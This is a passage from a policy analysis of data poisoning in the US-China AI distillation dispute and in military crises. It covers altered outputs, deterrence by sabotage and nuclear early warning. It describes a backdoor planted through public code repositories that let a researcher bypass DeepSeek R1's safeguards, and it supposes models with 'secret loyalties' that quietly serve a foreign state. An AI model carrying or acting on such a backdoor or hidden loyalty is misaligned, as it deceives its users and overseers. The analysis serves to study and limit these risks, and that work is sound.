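Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. The error does not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's own records support, but it is a reason not to accept every detail.

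China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of countering distillation. It did not say what these would be, and the phrase is a common diplomatic warning, not a claim to meet the conditions that international law sets for countermeasures.

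The foreign ministry was milder, telling the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" but also calling for closer cooperation, according to Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to hold talks later that month, and both sides expected to discuss AI. The coming talks may have given Beijing a reason for restraint.

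### Theft or normal practice?

American advocates of altered outputs see them as protection against theft. Anthropic argues that copying lets Chinese companies quickly and cheaply acquire abilities that took others years to develop. It adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Altering outputs looks more like handing a thief a faulty product than breaking into a competitor's factory, which is harder to justify morally.

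American law is less clear that any theft has taken place. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discussed this before a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025. (He is not Eric Jensen, Gary Corn's co-author on the law of poisoning.) In *Protecting Our Edge*, Jensen (2025) explains that copyright generally requires a human author, so a company can hardly claim copyright in its model's answers. Distillation also reproduces what a model can do without copying its code. It most clearly violates the provider's terms of service, and Jensen asked Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that breaks those terms.

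Beyond protection, Jensen said that in the most extreme cases the United States should consider covert action, including data poisoning, to "degrade and delay the use of stolen U.S. intellectual property." He cited American sabotage of Soviet industrial espionage in the 1980s, the period of the Farewell affair. Such an operation, carried out by a government against a rival's AI, would give China a much stronger reason to retaliate than an altered answer from a chatbot would.

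In *Questions for the Record from Representative Darrell Issa for Dr. Benjamin Jensen*, the subcommittee's chairman, Issa (2025), asked whether anyone had used poisoning or similar techniques to discourage theft before, and whether those techniques had worked in the long term. The official record of the hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), lists written replies from three other witnesses but none from Jensen.

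#### Mahmood's warning

In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued to the House committee on competition with China that China may move from copying American models to poisoning them. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), first describes a lone Western researcher's attack on a Chinese model. The researcher planted text in public code repositories in 2025, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek collected the text, and its R1 model learned a backdoor that let the researcher bypass the model's safeguards.

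Mahmood asked the committee to "consider the mirror image": if one person could do this to a leading Chinese model for almost nothing, Chinese intelligence could do far more damage to American models, since it could recruit insiders and pay for many attempts. The R1 case is evidence that a leading developer can train on planted text without noticing. But bypassing safeguards is a modest result compared with the "secret loyalties" that Mahmood fears, in which a model would quietly serve China in many situations without a trigger. He says researchers have theorised about such loyalties, and he gives no example of a Chinese attempt.

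Mahmood writes that a country can catch up in a technology race by innovating faster or by making its rival innovate more slowly. His reasoning suggests that each country might poison the other's AI for its own advantage rather than in retaliation. China would have a motive to slow American innovation even if no American company ever altered an answer, so if Mahmood is right, American restraint would not remove the danger.

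Fear of poisoning may already have slowed the Pentagon's use of AI, though no attack is known. Mahmood reports that Emil Michael, who heads the Pentagon's research and engineering, named insider threats and model poisoning at AI companies as obstacles to some uses of AI. Conti hoped to create this kind of distrust in China's armed forces.

Mahmood writes in his paper that the United States must "go on offense", but in his testimony he asks Congress mainly for defensive measures. He proposes a task force against distillation, minimum security standards for AI laboratories, protection for whistleblowers, and exercises in which the NSA would simulate attacks on American companies.

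#### The Chinese case

China's commerce ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use to learn from one another's models. It says that calling the practice an attack only when Chinese companies use it is a double standard. Anthropic partly agrees. It calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones.

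The ministry's defence is weaker on how the Chinese companies got access, because opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil someone else's model is different from distilling your own. The charge of a double standard also depends on how American companies obtained Chinese outputs. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, so an American company could train on their outputs without deceiving anybody. If American companies had used fake accounts or broken licence terms, the Chinese complaint would be much stronger.

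Whether distillation is normal practice or theft does not determine whether altering outputs is acceptable. A provider may have no duty to help competitors train on its answers, even if distillation is normal practice. But theft by competitors would not justify giving an innocent customer a deliberately worse answer.

### Which responses were retaliation

None of the public responses up to 9 September 2026 was retaliation in kind.

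| Response | What prompted it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's decoy tools | Suspected copying | Neither (defence) |
| Alibaba's ban on Claude Code | Hidden tracking, perhaps also Anthropic's accusation | Probably neither (a security precaution) |
| American threat of sanctions, July | Alleged copying | Another kind of retaliation, threatened |
| China's accusation against American companies, July | Probably the sanctions threat | Another kind of retaliation |
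| American agencies' naming of six companies | Alleged copying | Another kind of retaliation |
| American agencies' advice to alter outputs | Alleged copying | Neither (defence) |
| China's denials, September | The advisory | Neither |
| China's threat of countermeasures | Possible American action against Chinese companies | Another kind of retaliation, threatened |

How to classify altered outputs is debatable. They can meet the definition of data poisoning because they corrupt data that somebody will train on, and Mahmood lists data poisoning among the companies' defences. But they are not retaliation in kind, because they respond to copying, not to earlier poisoning. They can reasonably be called defence if they only make copying less useful, since a Chinese company can avoid the harm by not copying. A hidden backdoor would be an attack, even if the provider planted it only in answers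 to copiers.

Alibaba's ban could belong in a different category if the company's real aim was to punish Anthropic. China's threat is also hard to classify, because "countermeasures" could in principle include poisoning, though trade restrictions or penalties on American companies seem much more likely, since the ministry was warning against economic pressure.

There is little sign that altered outputs themselves provoked China. The commerce ministry objected to the accusation and to possible action against Chinese companies. Chen and Li, writing for a state-run newspaper, described the agencies' recommendations as "defensive measures for US firms." If Beijing regarded altered outputs as sabotage, its press would probably have used harsher language.

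But this reaction came only a day after the advisory. A company that trained on altered answers might need months to notice that its model was worse than expected, and might blame its own engineers. China could also retaliate in secret while issuing the same public denial. The dispute is therefore decent evidence that openly announced protection need not immediately lead to an exchange of poisoning, but weak evidence about how a government would react to covert poisoning of its military systems.

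If China wanted to reply in kind, it could target American companies that train on Chinese models' answers, the practice it complained of in July, by having those answers altered. The opportunity may be large, since Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in which Chinese models had attracted more use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. A Chinese provider could alter the answers it sends from its own servers to selected American customers. With an open-weight model that Americans run on their own computers, it would have to build the fault into the model before release, and Chinese users would receive it too.

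## How poisoning could escalate in a crisis or war

The companies and governments in the distillation dispute had days or weeks to respond, and no soldiers' lives were at stake. In a military crisis, commanders may have only hours to decide whether an AI system's failure is the start of an attack. Their decisions will depend partly on what each side planted in the other's systems years earlier.

### Why a state might plant its poison in advance

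A state can't improvise retaliation in kind once a crisis has begun. Suppose State B discovers the marked photographs while State A's troops are gathering on the border. To corrupt State A's classifier in return, State B must tamper with the training data, then wait for State A's engineers to train and install a new version. If recruiting an insider takes a year and State A updates its classifier every six months, the retaliation could take 18 months. False reports planted in a store that analysts search would take effect sooner, but State B would still need access to the store.

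Hoffman notes an argument by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan that such delays can be calming, because a state with no cyberattack ready cannot immediately retaliate with one. But the delay also gives a cautious government a reason to prepare. If State B might want to answer poisoning with poisoning, it has to plant its own in peacetime, before anyone has attacked it.

State B might also break into State A's networks for defensive reasons, because that is the most direct way to learn how State A hides poison, which would help State B protect its own classifier. If State A's engineers discover the intruder, they may be unable to tell whether it only read files, copied the model to study its weaknesses or altered labels. Hoffman therefore warns that the target may find an intrusion threatening whatever its motive. He set out to describe a worst case involving AI that defends computer networks,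 but the engineers would face much the same problem with a vehicle classifier.

Data poisoning can create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. This can arise even if neither state intends to strike first. For example, State A plants a backdoor in State B's military AI as insurance. State B finds the backdoor, or assumes it exists, and plants one in State A's AI. Both armies then depend on AI that may fail in a war, and each side has a reason to think the other is preparing for one.

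Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a similar problem in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They call it a trust dilemma, because each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. The same reasoning fits a state that wants a backdoor only as insurance. Suppose State A values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

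| | State B holds back | State B plants a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State A plants a backdoor | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that State B plants a backdoor, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) to State A, and planting is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Holding back is better only if p is below one-half. State B cannot easily prove that it has planted nothing, so a few alarming intelligence reports could push State A's estimate above that level. If State B reasons the same way, both states end up with an outcome worth 1 when they could have had 3. (A state that would gain by planting alone needs the threat of punishment to restrain it, as in the repeated game described earlier.)

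### Why the owner might use a backdoor early

Retraining may erase a backdoor, so the state that planted it faces what Hoffman calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma. A crisis makes the dilemma worse, because State B will probably want to retrain its classifier on new photographs of the border.

Suppose a war would cost State A 100 units if its backdoor failed and 60 if it worked. The backdoor has a 70 percent chance of working today, but an update next week will cut that to 35 percent. The expected costs of war are:

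war now = 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 100 = 72

war after the update = 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 100 = 86

If State A waits, it loses 86 only if war comes anyway. Starting the war now therefore lowers its expected loss only if it thinks the chance of a later war is above 72/86, or about 84 percent. If the update could not damage the backdoor, State A would also lose 72 in a later war, so it would never gain by starting one early.

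A government that still expects peace is therefore unlikely to attack just because it might lose a backdoor. That risk is much more dangerous when leaders already believe war is almost certain, and they may attack at a lower probability of war if surprise brings other advantages. Doubt about whether the backdoor will work raises the probability of war needed to justify an early attack. State A cannot test the backdoor, so a sober planner might put its chance of working at only 20 percent today and 10 percent after the update. On those figures, State A would have to be about 96 percent sure of war before attacking early made sense.

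State A could also use the backdoor without starting a war, for example by moving marked launchers closer to the border unseen. That would demand less of State A than a war and so might be more tempting, but State B could easily take it for the first step of an attack.

State B may feel the same pressure to hurry. Hoffman points out that a defender who suddenly finds a serious flaw and cannot fix it quickly may consider striking before the enemy can exploit it.

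### A surveillance failure with three possible causes

Suppose State A and State B are in a tense dispute over a border district. State B's drones have been counting about 40 of State A's missile launchers there every day, but one morning they count six.

State B's officers have to judge how likely it is that State A has sabotaged the classifier. Suppose sabotage would produce such a drop 80 percent of the time, while weather, careless updates and other ordinary causes produce one in 5 percent of weeks. In peacetime, the officers might have put the chance of sabotage in any week at 1 percent. After seeing the drop, they should raise it to about 14 percent:

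0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

In the crisis, the officers are more suspicious before they see the drop in the count. They start from 10 percent, so the same calculation for the same drop gives 64 percent.

Ordinary faults are also more common in a crisis, because drones fly more often, in worse weather and over places missing from the training photographs. If ordinary causes produce such a drop in 20 percent of weeks, the chance of sabotage is 31 percent. An officer who overlooked the increase in ordinary faults would be twice as confident of sabotage as the evidence justified.

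Even if State A is responsible, it may not have poisoned anything. In the Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) asked experts how an adversary would most likely attack military AI. Their list included blinding the sensors on surveillance craft, spreading misinformation to confuse the software, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers, but not corrupting training data.

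#### A real attack

In this version, State A has painted the mark on its launchers. State B's analysts check the footage by eye and find 34 launchers that the classifier labelled "civilian truck". They now know that State A prepared this in peacetime, but not what else it has corrupted. The software that directs State B's air defences may have come from the same supplier.

State B cannot retaliate in kind quickly unless it has its own backdoor ready. It could instead jam the launchers' communications, attack State A's command network, impose sanctions or bomb the launchers. Kunertova's report describes a workshop in which experts ranked similar responses to an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-guided drones. They tended to rank diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, followed by physical force, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves. They considered sanctions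 too slow for an immediate response.

State B might find it harder to wait. A backdoor that hides launchers is most useful just before they fire, so discovering it puts pressure on State B to destroy the launchers first. State A may have painted the mark only because it feared that State B would bomb the launchers, but State B cannot tell that from the footage.

#### A false alarm

In this example, the first snow of winter fell overnight, and most of State B's training photographs were taken in summer. The launchers are still there, and nobody has tampered with anything.

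State B nevertheless accuses State A of sabotage and disables part of its command network. State A's leaders believe they are innocent, so they see the attack as unprovoked and the accusation as a pretext. They might respond with their own cyberattack or move troops forward. The next ordinary fault in State A's systems will then look like further sabotage. Kunertova warns that complex military AI can fail in ways that are hard to distinguish from foreign interference.

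State B could test the classifier by flying the same drone over its own launchers, parked in the same snow. If the classifier missed those too, the weather would be the likely explanation. If it recognised them, the officers would have more reason to suspect State A. But the test might take an afternoon, which could be too long if commanders think missiles are about to arrive.

#### Switching the system off

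Suppose instead that the count fell because State A had withdrawn most of its launchers to calm the dispute. State B's commanders have just heard a rumour that the classifier is poisoned, so they distrust the lower count and switch the system off.

The commanders' analysts can watch only a tenth of the footage themselves, so the commanders no longer know what is happening in most of the district. They disperse their aircraft and put missile crews on alert. To State A, this looks like preparation for war in response to its concession, so it sends the launchers back.

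Conti counted an enemy's loss of trust in its AI as a benefit to the attacker, but in a crisis, an enemy that switches off a system it distrusts may also become more dangerous because it has less information. A believable rumour of poisoning might be enough to cause this, even if State A poisoned nothing. Leaving a suspect system on is risky too. Kunertova reports that decision-makers under time pressure may rely more heavily on corrupted AI outputs.

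### Early warning and nuclear command

These mistakes would be most dangerous in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect missile launches. Nuclear command systems carry information to a country's leaders and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

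Bad data has caused false warnings without any AI or sabotage. In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing.

Poisoning could defeat the practice of checking one warning system against another. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. If AI models interpret the signals from both systems and have learned the same error from the same poisoned data, the two could give false warnings together about once every 2.7 years. A poisoned system could also miss a real launch, so a government that feared this might be tempted to act on weaker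 evidence of an attack.

Discovering the poison could be as dangerous as the fault itself. If State B found a backdoor in its early-warning software, it might conclude that State A was planning a first strike against its nuclear weapons. State A may have meant only to corrupt the same contractor's software for conventional forces. If State C found State A's backdoor and triggered it during a crisis, as Hoffman warns another attacker might, State B would probably blame State A.

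Kunertova is less worried that AI will bring nuclear war closer. She argues that using AI offensively does not by itself change the point at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Participants in her workshop thought an attack's target, physical damage and casualties mattered more than whether it used AI. They considered it unacceptable to set off a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to disable drones' electronics.

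This is convincing for the case they discussed, but there AI guided the attacker's drones, and nobody had corrupted the defender's AI. By Kunertova's own test, blinding a country's early-warning system could be very serious because the target is so important. She also accepts that the speed and opacity of AI make it easier to escalate by accident. She therefore disagrees with Hoffman less than it first appears.

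Past restraint is only partly reassuring. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the absence of a great-power war during the Cold War to careful and sometimes barely successful management. Rivals could talk directly, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Kempkey and colleagues think AI may shorten decision times, but may also provide better tools for managing a crisis. A red line against poisoning would be harder to recognise than one against moving troops, because someone could cross it without either side noticing.

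### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

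The rivals' options would begin with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as insiders tampering with training data or hackers quietly making a training run produce a disappointing model. The options then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Data poisoning would therefore be one of the milder measures.

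Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, which makes sabotage easier to hide. This unpredictability also makes false alarms more likely, since a government whose expensive model performs poorly could blame a rival. It weakens deterrence too, because if State B thinks its engineers made a mistake, it will hire better ones and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a state can announce that it is ready without admitting to any particular operation.

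They propose that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They compare these safeguards to the 1972 treaty that deliberately kept both sides vulnerable by limiting American and Soviet missile defences.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that nobody has a reliable way to work out the right amount of deterrence. Poisoning is particularly hard to calibrate, because too little has no effect and too much could spread to hospitals and banks that use the same model.

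Their more serious objection is that better security could remove the milder options. If a leading AI project could resist hackers and insiders, its rivals could stop it only with missiles. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its opponent was training a dangerous model there, and the conflict could become nuclear. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might attack such a project because it expected, perhaps wrongly, that the war would stay limited.

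Deterrence would also get harder as algorithms and chips improve, because developers may no longer need huge data centres and rivals would then find the projects harder to locate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because it could buy time and because racing to build such systems also carries a risk of nuclear war. They don't claim to know whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk.

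MAIM is a weak argument for poisoning ordinary military AI. It is meant to stop the rare project that could threaten a rival's survival, and a vehicle classifier poses no such threat. A state that sabotaged every useful military system would also give its rivals no reason to show restraint.

### What could limit escalation

Some of the best protections do not require an agreement. State B's commanders would have less reason to panic if analysts regularly practised counting launchers without the classifier. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain secondary systems, rehearse using them, and use more varied sources of early warning. Hoffman wants AI to "fail gracefully", so that one model's failure does not ruin everything that depends on it. A fallback also reduces what an attacker gains from a backdoor, making it less tempting to plant or use one.

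Good records of where data came from would help with the false alarm. If State B could quickly confirm that nobody had altered its launcher photographs since its own soldiers took them, it could look for other causes, such as snow. The records would have to exist before the crisis, because reconstructing them could take months.

#### Talks between the United States and China

Direct contact could give China and the United States time to check what happened. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, after President Xi visited Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry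 said the two governments would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

The channel could cover poisoning, but its scope is vague. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

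Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better testing could help each country find faults, though neither is likely to share its best methods for detecting poison. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' article of the same name (2026).

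In the example of the missing launchers, a call would be most useful if State A could offer information State B could check. A denial is weak evidence, because State A would deny sabotage whether or not it was guilty. But if State A had withdrawn the launchers, it could say where they were and invite State B to look at satellite images.

#### Exempting nuclear command

Rivals could also agree never to interfere with the data behind nuclear command and early warning. Each side has a selfish reason to keep part of this promise, since State A gains nothing if State B's computers falsely detect an attack by State A. The incentive to hold back is weaker for poisoning that hides a real launch, because an aggressor might want that. It is also hard to define which data would be off limits, because the same satellites and software may serve nuclear and conventional forces.

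Existing commitments cover who makes decisions but not the data they rely on. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Human involvement is a useful safeguard, but a general could still approve a strike because poisoned data produced a false warning.

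In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the risks and benefits of military AI. The voluntary 2015 UN norm against hidden functions comes closer to a rule on backdoors.

#### Why compliance is hard to verify

A promise not to alter training data is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has worked best when inspectors could easily distinguish the forbidden activity from civilian work, and when it was not part of the wider economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Poisoning meets neither, because it may consist of a few false labels in a dataset that companies and armies share.

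Inspection could even make poisoning easier. State A would need to see the training data and the model to check that its own agents had left nothing in State B's classifier, and it would need the same access to design a better attack. Kunertova advises NATO to keep adversaries from understanding its sensitive AI, and other militaries probably want to protect theirs in the same way.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project on site and report only whether it followed the rules. They call the idea speculative. Inspecting for poisoning would be especially difficult, because current filters often miss poison and both states would have to trust that nobody had poisoned the inspector.

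An agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say there are few concrete proposals for enforcing agreements on advanced AI. Any penalty for poisoning would depend on identifying who did it. A ban on poisoning nuclear command might still be worth having, because it would give officials a reason to refuse such an operation and make getting caught more embarrassing. But no government could safely rely on the ban instead of a backup system that its officers had practised using.
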